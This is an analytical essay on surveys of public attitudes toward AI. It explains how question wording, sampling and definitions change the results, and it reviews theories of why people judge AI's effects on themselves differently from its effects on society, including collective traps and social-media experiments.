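Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 47 countries and found almost the reverse of Gallup's pattern. In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly and 57% trusted it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. Egypt was among the countries with consistently high use and trust, but in Gallup's study it was one of the three where negative feelings prevailed. The most likely reason is that the samples differed. Two-thirds of respondents in the 47 countries used AI regularly, while the median share who had *ever* used it in Gallup's study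 was 43%, so Gillespie and colleagues probably reached a much more connected part of the public.

Both studies found that worry is widespread in rich countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that people who used the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, yet the United States was one of the most concerned countries. Brazil and Greece were too, which suggests that wealth and heavy use do not fully explain the concern.

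Explanations for why some countries worry more are largely guesswork. Diego-Rosell told Gault that general stress in Egypt and Palestine may be affecting people's answers, but that Gallup's data can't separate this from their views of AI. Gallup also had no results yet for France or Germany, so it is too early to say how far the pattern extends across the West.

### Whether familiarity builds confidence

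NORC concluded from its trust results that "familiarity with AI appears to build confidence". Gallup found a similar relationship but interpreted it more cautiously. Gault reports that Gallup said the survey could not show whether trust makes people use AI more, using AI makes them trust it, or both. Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question".

Gallup's caution is justified and applies equally to NORC. NORC ran three surveys in 2025 but asked about trust only in the last, so it has no record of anyone's trust before and after they took up AI. One could equally cite NORC's results as evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI. Of the people who trusted AI's information, about 33% used it daily and 15% never did. Of those who did not trust it, about 8% used it daily and 60% never did.

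To increase AI use, NORC recommends demonstrating its real-world benefits to sceptical groups and providing more user education. The results would depend on which reading is correct. If experience builds trust, people who start using AI as a result should come to trust it about as much as today's users do. If today's users are mostly people who were already inclined to trust it, the newcomers may stay sceptical or soon stop using it.

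In Gallup's figures, occasional users of AI worried slightly more than people who had never used it, by 6 points in the United States and 3 in Canada. This doesn't fit either explanation well. If experience steadily calmed people, occasional users should have worried less than never-users, and if worry were the main thing keeping people away, never-users should have worried most. The differences are small enough to be chance. But many non-users say they aren't interested in chatbots, and people with no interest in a technology may not spend much time worrying about it.

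## How wording and interpretation change the answers

Two polls from 2025 asked very different questions about AI and gave very different impressions of American opinion. The yearly *AI Monitor* (Ipsos, 2025) asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed, a net score of +1. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about feelings toward AI and found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned, a net score of −40.

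| | Ipsos | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Products and services using artificial intelligence" | "The increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" |
| Judgment | Benefits against drawbacks | Excitement against concern |
| Format | Agree or disagree with one favourable statement | Pick one of three answers |
| Middle option | None in the published results (17% gave neither answer) | "Equally concerned and excited" (38% picked it) |
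| Sample | About 1,000 people aged 18–74 from an online platform | 5,023 adults from a randomly recruited panel |
| Dates | 21 March–4 April 2025 | 9–15 June 2025 |

The ten weeks between the polls probably don't explain the contrast, because Pew's result had barely moved since August 2024, when concern led by 51% to 11%. The middle option can't explain it alone either. If Pew had removed that option and all 38% who chose it had picked "more excited" instead, concern would still have led by 50% to 48%.

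Whether a question asks about benefits or emotions matters more. Ipsos also asked respondents whether AI products and services made them nervous and whether they made them excited. Among Americans, 64% said nervous and 38% said excited. The same people split evenly on benefits, but their net score on emotions, excitement minus nervousness, was −26, which is closer to Pew's −40 than to an even split.

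But a question about benefits doesn't always produce an even split. In the same June survey, Pew asked people to rate the benefits and risks of AI "for society as a whole" separately. Only 25% rated the benefits high or very high, while 57% rated the risks that way. These questions ask for a judgment, as Ipsos's statement does, but the answers were heavily negative. This is most likely because "products and services" brings to mind things people chose to install or buy, such as a map app that avoids traffic, while "society as a whole" does not.

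A third poll falls in between. In mid-August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks for society, and 25% saw more benefits, 36% saw more drawbacks, 20% saw them as equal and 19% didn't know, a net score of −11. YouGov and Ipsos both use online panels of volunteers and both asked about benefits and drawbacks, so the 12-point difference between them probably comes mostly from the words "for society" and the extra answer options. A week earlier, YouGov (2025) had asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and 32% said positive. That is 7 points more than said the benefits would be greater, although most readers would take the two questions to be the same.

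Differences between the samples may explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody can say how much without asking both kinds of sample both questions.

Summaries often drop the wording that produced a result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, says in its overview of public opinion that majorities in most countries think "AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks". That sentence does not mention that the figures come from Ipsos's question about products and services.

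### Asking about mixed feelings

Pew's question also requires people to weigh two feelings against each other. Someone who is very excited about AI but slightly more worried about it counts as "more concerned", as does someone who feels only dread. A person who feels little either way has no option that fits, and presumably picks "equally concerned and excited".

Concern looks less dominant when people can select as many feelings as they like. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 31 March to 2 April 2026, people chose words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI; 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited, so 89% were at least as concerned as excited. Depending on the poll and how its answers are grouped, either just under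 half of Americans or nearly nine in ten could be described as concerned about AI.

Gallup ran into the same difficulty when it tested a choice between "hopeful" and "worried" for its worldwide survey. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried, which the draft question would have recorded only as hopeful. Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup replaced the choice with a yes-or-no question about each feeling. The new questions suit people with mixed feelings better but don't show which feeling is stronger.

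### Two surveys of frequent users

Wording also affects how optimistic frequent users of AI appear. In November 2025, NORC asked what AI would do to American society over the next 20 years. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 66% expected it to make society better and 31% worse. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country over 10 years, heavy users split evenly.

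The two surveys agree closely about everyone else, as their net scores show.

| | NORC | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent users | +35 | 0 |
| All adults | −17 | −21 |
| People who do not use AI | −46 | −45 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a frequent user. NORC's daily users made up 21% of adults, while Annenberg's heavy users, who did not have to use AI every day, made up about 34%. Combining NORC's daily and weekly users gives a group of similar size (37% of adults). About 59% of that group expected a better society and 38% a worse one, a net score of +21, so the narrower definition accounts for about 14 of the 35 points. Even "daily" is a broad category. Lau and Nugroho write that in Gallup's test interviews, people who used AI once a day felt very differently about it from people who used it several times a day.

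NORC's middle option was that AI will "not make much difference", while Annenberg's was that its impact will be equally positive and negative. A person who expects both new cures and mass layoffs can choose Annenberg's middle option but not NORC's. Only 3% of NORC's daily users chose the middle option, compared with 37% of Annenberg's heavy users.

That option could explain the remaining 21 points, but to match NORC's result, about four in five of the heavy users in Annenberg's middle group would have had to choose the positive side if forced to pick one. Such a lopsided split is possible, since people who use a tool every day may lean towards it when pressed. Pollsters could find out by asking those in the middle which way they lean, as they do with undecided voters.

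The time horizon may also contribute. Someone who expects a decade of disruption followed by large gains would be pessimistic if asked about the next 10 years and optimistic if asked about the next 20. Chance matters too, because the margin of error on the 21-point difference is about 15 points, and Annenberg's heavy users had leaned negative in the spring.

The gap between users and non-users is 81 points in NORC's data but 45 in Annenberg's. The claim that regular users are optimistic about AI's effect on society depends on a question that gave people with mixed expectations almost no other answer to choose.

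### What people picture

A respondent has to decide what "AI" means before answering a question about it. In its February 2026 survey, Pew asked which technology first came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or language models, 4% the internet or technology in general, and 3% search engines. A further 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology.

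These answers are evidence against the popular explanation that the public is pessimistic about AI because people picture frightening film robots instead of the chatbots they know and like. Even if all of the 8% who thought of robots were pessimists, and thinking of chatbots instead would have made them all optimists, the public's net score would rise by only 16 points, leaving Pew's 2025 score at −24. However, people asked about AI's impact may not be judging the first thing that AI brings to mind.

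Reading a definition of AI can change how some people understand it, though apparently not most. The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate social issues, asked people to define AI before and after reading one of several short definitions. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to describe it as sentient.

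Pollsters define AI in very different ways. Before its 2025 question about concern, Pew Research Center (2025) told respondents that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech. Gallup tried a similarly abstract definition in its interviews and found that it confused people, so it now describes AI by its common uses and names particular tools. This is easier to understand, but it prompts respondents to think of chatbots and image generators rather than, say, software that screens job applicants.

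### Thinking about oneself or about society

People who picture the same technology may still judge it by different standards. Second Raven, a research firm, tried to explain the contrast between Ipsos and Pew by asking people what they had been thinking about when they answered. On 30 October 2025, the firm put Ipsos's statement about products and services to 500 US adults, and then an AI interviewer asked them follow-up questions.

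Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most respondents judged AI by its effects on individuals, such as whether it saves time or helps find information. The other 36% considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and the two groups answered very differently.

| What respondents considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed | Net score |
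|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only individual effects | 64% | 62% | 10% | +52 |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% | −8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% | +30 |

Weighting the groups by size gives 51% agreement (0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31) and 20% disagreement, which matches the published totals within rounding.

Second Raven's study was meant to explain Ipsos's result but did not reproduce it. Ipsos had found 42% agreement and 41% disagreement with the same statement, whereas only 20% of Second Raven's sample disagreed. Second Raven's survey came seven months later and had a small sample, but neither fact easily accounts for the 21-point difference. The answer options may have differed, because 30% of Second Raven's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% of Ipsos's.

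Second Raven describes the two groups as giving "nearly opposite answers", but one group was strongly favourable and the other was divided. The second group had about 180 people, so the margin of error on its net score would be around 12 points even if the sample were random, and its score of −8 is compatible with an even split. The difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

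Second Raven doesn't establish that thinking about society caused the less favourable answers, because it didn't assign anybody a way of thinking. People gave their answer first and their reasons afterwards, so the reasons may be rationalisations. Someone who dislikes AI because it seems creepy may mention unemployment when asked to explain, because that sounds like a better reason. People who already dislike AI may also read more about its effects on society.

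Pew's open questions give some support to this suspicion. Pew asked some of the people who rated AI's benefits for society high to give their main reason, and did the same with people who rated its risks high. In the first group, 41% said AI makes people more efficient, while only 13% mentioned health, medicine or science. Although the question was about society, these respondents often gave the sort of reason a satisfied user would give. So people's reasons may depend on whether they are explaining AI's benefits or its risks, as well as on whether they are thinking of themselves or of society.

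People's stated reasons for worrying about AI also vary with how researchers collect them. Job displacement was the most frequent worry in Second Raven's interviews. In Pew's survey, only 9% of people who rated the risks high gave job loss as their main reason, and 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

Second Raven predicts that approval of AI will fall as more Americans consider its effects on society. If thinking about society lowers approval, and everyone came to think like the 36%, agreement with the statement would drop from 50% to 31%. If people instead think about society because they already dislike AI, drawing attention to society would change far fewer answers. An experiment could test which explanation is right by asking a random half of the sample to think about their own lives before answering and the other half to think about the country. Second Raven sells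 the kind of AI interview used in the study, and its article ends by recommending such interviews, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that ordinary polls mislead.

### Experiments with terms

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether the name given to a decision-making system changes how people see it. According to the news site Tech Monitor, participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more complex and more human-like than the alternatives, and as less controllable than a "computer program" or a "robot". In a second experiment, participants read about a system that made decisions about workers, such as who gets which task. Changing only the system's name affected how fair and trustworthy they found it.

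The work predates ChatGPT, and "AI" may now bring to mind something more familiar. A concrete name also doesn't necessarily make people more favourable. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two studies, and participants consistently preferred "algorithm". This counts against the theory that people report good experiences with chatbots because "chatbot" is a friendlier word than "AI". But the participants were choosing a source of help with decisions, and a chatbot may seem less suited to that than to drafting a letter.

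Pew changed its wording in a way that resembles Langer's experiments. In November 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in December 2022 it shortened this to "artificial intelligence (AI)". If the longer phrase sounds more controllable, concern should have risen after the change. The share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 15%. This suggests the change had little effect on concern, though an underlying fall in concern over those 13 months could have hidden an increase caused by the wording.

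### Agreement bias and question order

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Ipsos gave Americans only a favourable statement about benefits, so this habit would have raised the share who agreed, which was 42%.

Even a modest amount of agreement bias could change which side appears to be ahead. Suppose that 10% of Ipsos's American respondents agree with any statement and the rest answer consistently. Then 32% really see more benefits and 41% do not. If Ipsos had instead asked whether AI products have more *drawbacks* than benefits, 51% would have agreed and 32% disagreed, giving drawbacks a 19-point lead instead of a near tie. The 10% is hypothetical, but Pew's tests of opt-in samples suggest that such respondents are especially common among volunteers. Pollsters can measure the effect by giving each version to a random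 half of the sample.

Agreement bias is hard to recognise from pairs of opposite statements alone. In an online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 69.5% agreed with a statement about harmful unintended outcomes of AI and 51.7% agreed with one about valuable unintended outcomes. At least 21% must have agreed with both. Some of them may agree with any statement, but a thoughtful respondent could also agree with both, since both can be true.

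Questions that ask only how *concerned* people are may invite worry, but people's answers also depend on the danger described. In June 2025, Pew used this format to ask about two opposite dangers. About half of adults (51%) were extremely or very concerned that people's abilities would get worse because of AI, while only 21% were that concerned that people would miss out by being too reluctant to use it.

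The order of questions can affect the answers. Someone who has just rated AI's risks, for example, may still be thinking about scams when rating its benefits. Pew therefore randomly assigned some respondents to get the benefit questions first and others the risk questions first. It also reversed the order of the answer options for some respondents, so that "more excited" did not always come first.

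Randomising the question order stops such effects from all pushing the total the same way, though it doesn't remove them from anyone's answers. Pew's data file records the order each person saw, so an analyst could compare the two groups and learn how much asking about risks first lowers the ratings of benefits. The published percentages combine the two orders, so they don't show this.

### Five surveys with different wording

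In November 2026, Roser, the founder of the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys from that year on Americans' views of AI. All used random samples, and each asked a different question. Despite the differences in wording, more people were negative than positive in all five. The balance varied a good deal, as three of them show.

| Survey | What the question compares | Positive | Negative | Other answers | Net score |
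|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Excitement and concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 38% | −43 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Positive and negative impact on the country over 10 years | 18% | 39% | 43% | −21 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Good and harm in one's own day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% | −21 |

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's poll but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Most of the difference comes from the positive answers, whose share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll, while the negative shares were 3 points apart. Pew's positive answer, "more excited than concerned," is demanding, because many people who expect AI to do them some good are not excited about it.

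The other two surveys were Gallup's, in which 9% chose the positive answer, and one that Ipsos ran in October 2026 for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Roser reports that 17% of respondents in the Ipsos survey called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Ipsos had found an even split in 2025, but it found a negative balance in this survey, which asked a randomly recruited panel about society.

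Americans gave more negative than positive answers about AI in general on five different questions. A quirk of wording could push one result down but is unlikely to affect all five, so Pew's phrasing does not account for the negative balance, although it partly accounts for a figure like "five to one".

Roser's title, *No matter how you ask*, is nevertheless too broad, because all five questions are about AI in general rather than AI products, particular uses or the respondent's own chatbot. People often give favourable answers to those more specific questions, as Annenberg's respondents did on medical research and chatbot users did on their own productivity.

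## Theories of why personal and societal judgments differ

Wording can't explain the whole divergence. Pew's two forecast questions of February 2026 were worded alike, yet the net score for society was 16 points below the one for oneself. Psychologists and political scientists found similar differences on other subjects decades before ChatGPT. Some of their explanations treat one of the two answers as a mistake, while others allow both to be right.

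Most of these older theories address only the gap between what people expect for themselves and what they expect for society. They do little to explain why someone would praise her chatbot today yet expect AI to make her own life worse.

### Optimism about one's own risks

For a 1980 paper, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, because the members of a group can't, on average, have better chances than the group's average.

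To look for the cause, Weinstein had students list what they thought influenced their own chances of eight future events and showed the lists to a second group of students. Reading the lists reduced the second group's optimism about their own chances but did not eliminate it. People apparently think of their own advantages and forget that others may have just as many. A bookkeeper may count on her clients' loyalty to protect her job without considering that other bookkeepers have loyal clients too.

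If this is what happens in AI surveys, workers who read other workers' reasons for feeling safe should feel less safe themselves. The gap should also be wider for harms that people think they can control, because Weinstein found that perceived control affected how optimistic people were. For example, it should be wider for job loss, which a worker can retrain to avoid, than for higher electricity prices, which a worker can't do much about.

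The theory fits Pew's forecasts only loosely. Weinstein's students compared themselves with an average classmate, whereas Pew asked about society as a whole. Pew's respondents were also pessimistic about themselves on balance, so they were optimistic only in that they expected less harm to themselves than to society.

Some apparent optimism may be a statistical artifact. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), a critique of this research, showed that such artifacts can make unbiased answers look optimistic. Suppose AI will eliminate the jobs of 10 workers in 100, and every worker knows who will lose their job. The average risk is 10%. If a pollster asks each worker to compare her own risk with the average, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), 90 will answer −3 and 10 will answer +3. The average answer is −2.4, which looks very optimistic even though every worker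 answered correctly.

Kruger and Burrus (2004) proposed a different cause of the bias. They argued that people asked to compare their own chances with the average person's think mostly about their own. When an event is rare, their own chance seems low, so they conclude that it is lower than other people's, and they make the opposite mistake when an event is common. People should therefore be too optimistic about rare harms and too pessimistic about common ones, and Kruger and Burrus found that they were.

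In an AI survey, respondents would then rate themselves less likely than average to lose a job to AI this year but more likely than average to see a fake AI-made video. A British result from King's College London suggests the opposite, since far more people thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think than thought it had harmed their own. Many respondents apparently regard this harm as common but exempt themselves. This is only weak evidence, because respondents were not asked to compare their own chances with the average person's.

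### Media influence on others and on beliefs about society

Respondents' claim that their own thinking was exempt resembles the third-person effect, which *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (Davison, 1983) described for mass media. People who see a persuasive message generally think it affects others more than themselves, and they sometimes act on that belief whether or not the message has any effect.

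One of Davison's examples, quoted in the blog post *The Third Person Effect*, comes from two 1945 American surveys. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes toward Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

Davison asked whether "we underestimate effects on ourselves" rather than misjudge the effects on other people. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays, for example, may notice her classmates' writing getting worse but not her own. In that case, her more pessimistic answer about AI's effect on other people would be the accurate one.

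The effect has held up well in later surveys. *The Third-Person Effect* (1999), a telephone survey of 721 American adults about the media's general influence and its effects on morality, found robust evidence that people think the media influence others more than themselves. It also tested the prediction that people who see others as more easily influenced are more willing to restrict media messages.

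Davison's theory covers only those AI harms that involve influencing people's minds, such as misinformation, flattery from chatbots or a loss of the habit of thinking for oneself. It gives no reason to expect a gap between personal and societal judgments about layoffs or electricity bills. A survey that found equally wide gaps on all of these would suggest a more general cause. Even for chatbots, the theory applies only by analogy, since Davison was writing about messages that many people receive, not private conversations with a machine.

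In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed another role for the media, which they called the impersonal impact hypothesis. They suggested that news reports change how common or serious people think a problem is in society, but do much less to change how likely people think it is to happen to them. Their three studies supported this. The hypothesis is easy to confuse with Davison's third-person effect, which is about how readers think a newspaper affects other readers, not how it changes their own beliefs.

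The hypothesis is plausible for AI because people have other evidence about their own lives. A nurse can see whether software has replaced anyone on her ward, but she has to rely on news reports to judge employment across the country. Her belief about the country may still be at least as accurate. Her ward may be unusual, and the reports may be good.

If Tyler and Cook's account applies, the gap should widen after a burst of alarming coverage and should be larger among people who follow such coverage closely. Surveys that record people's exposure to news about ChatGPT can test part of this. Two results in the earlier polls fit it poorly:

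- Between Quinnipiac's polls of 2025 and 2026, the net score for AI's effect on daily life fell by 15 points, exactly as much as the net score for education. If bad news drove the change, it seems to have affected personal forecasts too.
- Older Americans generally follow the news more closely than younger ones, but in Pew's data the gap was smallest among people aged 65 and over. Many of them were unsure about their own future, though, and following the news in general is not the same as reading about AI.

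Neither result rules out the hypothesis. A much better test would be an experiment that randomly assigned people news stories about AI and then asked for their judgments about both themselves and society.

### Judging the nation instead of one's own finances

Political scientists found a related puzzle in elections. American voters tend to punish the president's party when the economy does badly. Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, used individual voters' survey answers to test whether this happens because people who lose jobs or income vote against that party. They found that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence on congressional voting from 1956 to 1976.

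Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, contrasted two kinds of voter. A "pocketbook" voter asks how her own household has done, and a "sociotropic" voter asks how the nation's economy has done. They looked for pocketbook voting in several places and found little of it. Among people who had not voted for Congress in 1972 but did so in 1974, for example, economic misfortunes in private life had nothing to do with whom they chose. Personal unemployment did seem to affect presidential votes, but in 1976 that effect vanished once the two researchers accounted for age, race, sex and social status. (In 1972 it did not.)

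The finding that people vote on the national economy surprised people, including its discoverers, Kinder and Kiewiet. *From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes*, a later paper, treats it as the consensus view but quotes their remark that personal experiences are "compelling in ways that vicarious experiences cannot be".

This theory concerns which of the two judgments people use when they form a political opinion, not why they expect worse for society than for themselves. If it carries over to AI, support for regulation should depend much more on what people expect AI to do to the country than on whether their own chatbot is useful. A satisfied user who wants strict rules would be like the typical voter of the 1970s, who gave more weight to how the country was doing than to personal experience.

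Voters who consider the national economy need not be unselfish, because they may be using it as a guide to their own prospects. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, notes that Kinder and Kiewiet warned against equating concern for the national economy with concern for other people. Lockerbie also argues that voters weigh both considerations.

What a survey asks about may affect how much people judge AI by its effects on society. Most of Second Raven's respondents thought only of effects on individuals when they judged "products and services using artificial intelligence". A question about regulation presumably makes people think more about the country, as an election does.

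### When a useful tool makes everyone worse off

Someone can correctly report that a tool helps her and also correctly believe that she would be better off if it didn't exist. Suppose ten people are looking for similar jobs, and each can use a chatbot to write applications. A person who uses it gains 2 points, in saved time and better letters. But each user also adds to the number of applications, and employers respond with extra tests and interviews. For each user, everyone in the group loses 0.5 points, including the user and anyone who still writes her own letters. If all ten use the chatbot, each gains 2 points and loses 5.

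If n people use the chatbot, each user ends up with 2 − 0.5n and each non-user with −0.5n. The table shows how one member's result depends on what the other nine do.

| Number of others who use it | If she uses it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 9 | −3 | −4.5 |

Suppose each of ten people gains 2 points from using a chatbot, but each person's use causes 5 points of harm, shared equally among all ten. Whatever the others do, each person is 1.5 points better off using it, because they gain 2 and bear only 0.5 of the harm they cause. So all ten use it, and each ends up with −3, whereas each would have had 0 if nobody had used it. Anyone who quit alone would drop from −3 to −4.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

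If a pollster surveyed the group, all ten would say that the chatbot helps them and that its spread has been bad. None of them would have misjudged anything or been misled by news coverage.

They would also say that its spread has been bad for *them*. So equal harm to everyone can explain a big drop from firsthand reports to personal forecasts, like the one in Pew's survey. Chatbot users there gave productivity a net score of +52, while the public gave its own future −8. Equal harm can't explain the further drop to −24 for society, because if everyone is harmed equally, each person's future is as bad as the group's.

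For some members to benefit overall while the group loses, the harm has to fall unevenly. Suppose each user still does 5 points of harm in total, but it all falls on the same five members, at 1 point each. Those five still gain by using the chatbot, because their own use gives them 2 points and does them only 1 point of harm. When all ten members use it, the five who are harmed end up with −8 each and the other five with +2 each. The group's total is still −30. All ten can then truthfully say that the chatbot has been bad for the group, and five of them can also say that it has been good for them overall.

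### Evidence of a trap on social media

Economists have found real behaviour of this kind among college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments in 2023 with students across the United States, 371 of whom used TikTok and 235 of whom used Instagram. (The *American Economic Review* published the paper in December 2025.)

The researchers first measured how much they would have to pay each student to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. They offered a series of choices between keeping the account and receiving a sum of money, which narrowed the amount to a range of $20. They then asked how much each student would need if the other participating students at the university had also been asked to quit for money.

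Finally, each student chose on behalf of all participants at the university, including herself. If she preferred a shared shutdown, the researchers asked whshe would still choose it over, for example, receiving $40 and leaving everything as it was. If she turned down the $40, they counted her as willing to pay at least that much for the shutdown.

| Users' answers for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
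|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if other students had been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 to have everyone leave. Students who didn't use TikTok were even keener on a shutdown. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the research, reports that users and non-users together would have been willing to pay an average of $43 for one. Instagram is a weaker case. Its median user would have wanted about $10 to accept a shutdown, and so was not trapped by this measure.

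When the researchers asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. This trap differs slightly from the one in the job-application example, where the flood of letters hurts users and non-users alike. On social media, as Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the decisive harm falls only on people who stay away, and they can avoid it only by joining. Chatbots could produce both kinds of harm, since a worker who gives up hers while her colleagues keep theirs may also start to look slow.

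To test whether students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, where a non-user doesn't miss much when others use them. Students valued these apps less when deciding for everyone, but on average they still wanted a large payment to accept a shutdown. Popular digital tools are therefore not all traps, and it is an open question whether chatbots are more like TikTok or maps.

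Readers have good reason not to take the dollar figures too literally. Bursztyn and colleagues promised a mass shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of reaching that target at 45%. The researchers never reached it, so no shutdown took place, and they concede that their instructions came close to deception.

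The students were also a selected group, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed and 39% of those who declined said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47% for all the Instagram users who started the survey.

The TikTok result depends more on the question asked. While 60% of users would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. A month off together may appeal to people as a holiday, even if they don't wish the platform had never existed.

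### What widespread use reveals

About half of American adults use chatbots. One could argue that this settles whether people want AI, because what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they tell a pollster. Economists call this the revealed-preference argument. It has some force, because stating an opinion takes little effort, and a person who calls AI a menace but opens a chatbot every morning evidently gets something from it.

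But her choice shows only that she prefers using the chatbot to not using it *while other people have theirs*. She has never been able to choose a world where nobody has one, so her behaviour can't show what she thinks of that world. The social media experiment gave people something close to that option. Some 92% of TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit alone, and 60% would have paid for everyone to quit, so at least 52% must fall into both groups. For Instagram, the overlap is at least 32%. The ordinary revealed-preference standard would class all of these people as approving of the platform, even though they would pay for everyone to quit it.

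The argument therefore fails as a general rule. Still, many chatbot users are probably glad that chatbots exist, just as people who use maps on their phones are glad that maps exist. But usage figures are also compatible with wanting chatbots gone, so pollsters have to ask people which attitude they hold.

A better reply from defenders of AI is that the public may be wrong about how large the collective harm is. In the job-application example, the result of universal use depends on how many points each user makes each member of the group lose. If the loss is 0.5 points, everyone ends up with −3. If it is 0.1 points, everyone ends up with 2 − 10 × 0.1 = +1. Universal use leaves everyone better off as long as the loss is below 0.2 points, the break-even level.

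A user knows the 2-point benefit from experience, but she has to estimate the harm from news reports, conversation and guesswork. If she believes it is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, she will say that the chatbot helps her and harms society, and only the first judgment will be correct. Her answers will look the same as those of someone in a real trap. The explanations from psychology may help explain this error, since alarming news or a low opinion of other people's judgment could inflate her estimate.

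Bursztyn and colleagues accept a version of this point for social media. They write that the harm from being left out could be real exclusion or could come from misperceptions. The amount students would pay measures how strongly they believe in the harm, and a strong belief can be false. Still, the students had used these platforms for years and had some experience of how they affect a campus. People who forecast AI's effect on society over 20 years have far less to go on, so their errors could be much larger, in either direction. If the true harm is 0.8 points, someone who believes it is 0.5 worries too little.

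### Survey patterns that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a single pair of percentages is consistent with nearly all of them. More specific survey questions could distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about one's own risks | Workers' estimates of their own risk of losing a job average well below the share of workers they expect to lose theirs | The two figures match |
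| Neglect of the average person | People put themselves below average for rare harms and above average for common ones | They put themselves below average for both |
| Third-person effect | The gap is wide for misinformation and dependence on chatbots, and narrow for layoffs and utility bills | The gap is about the same for all harms |
| Impersonal impact | News stories worsen forecasts for society and hardly change personal ones | Both forecasts change equally |
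| National-economy voting | Views on regulation follow forecasts for the country | They follow personal forecasts or firsthand reports |
| Collective harm | Users would not give up chatbots alone but would choose for everyone to give them up | Users want chatbots to stay available to everyone |

In the 2023 version of their paper, Bursztyn and colleagues asked students to choose, hypothetically, between everyone, only themselves or nobody deactivating their accounts. For both platforms, students favoured everyone deactivating. A pollster could easily look for the collective-harm pattern among chatbot users by offering them the same three options, preferably about a workplace or a school, where people can imagine a shared decision.

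Testing for optimism requires asking workers to estimate their own risk as a number, which YouGov's job questions did not do. Suppose workers put their own chance of losing their job to AI within a year at 4% on average, but expect 12% of all workers to lose theirs. In a random sample, those answers can't both be right. Percentages also avoid the statistical illusion that arises when people compare themselves with an average. Even if a few workers bore nearly all the risk, well-informed workers' estimates of their own risk would average out to the correct overall rate.

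To find out which figure was wrong, the pollster would have to go back to the same workers a year later and count how many had lost their jobs to AI. If 4% had, the workers had judged their own prospects well but been too pessimistic about everyone else's. If 12% had, they had been too optimistic about their own.

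## Laboratory experiments on learning risks by description and by experience

Chatbot users learn what a chatbot is good for by using it, but they learn what AI may do to employment or elections mostly from other people's accounts. That difference alone could make their firsthand reports differ from their general attitudes. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have used small gambles for money to test how much the way people learn about risks affects their choices. Their main finding, called the description–experience gap, is that people choose differently when they are told the odds than when they learn the odds by trying.

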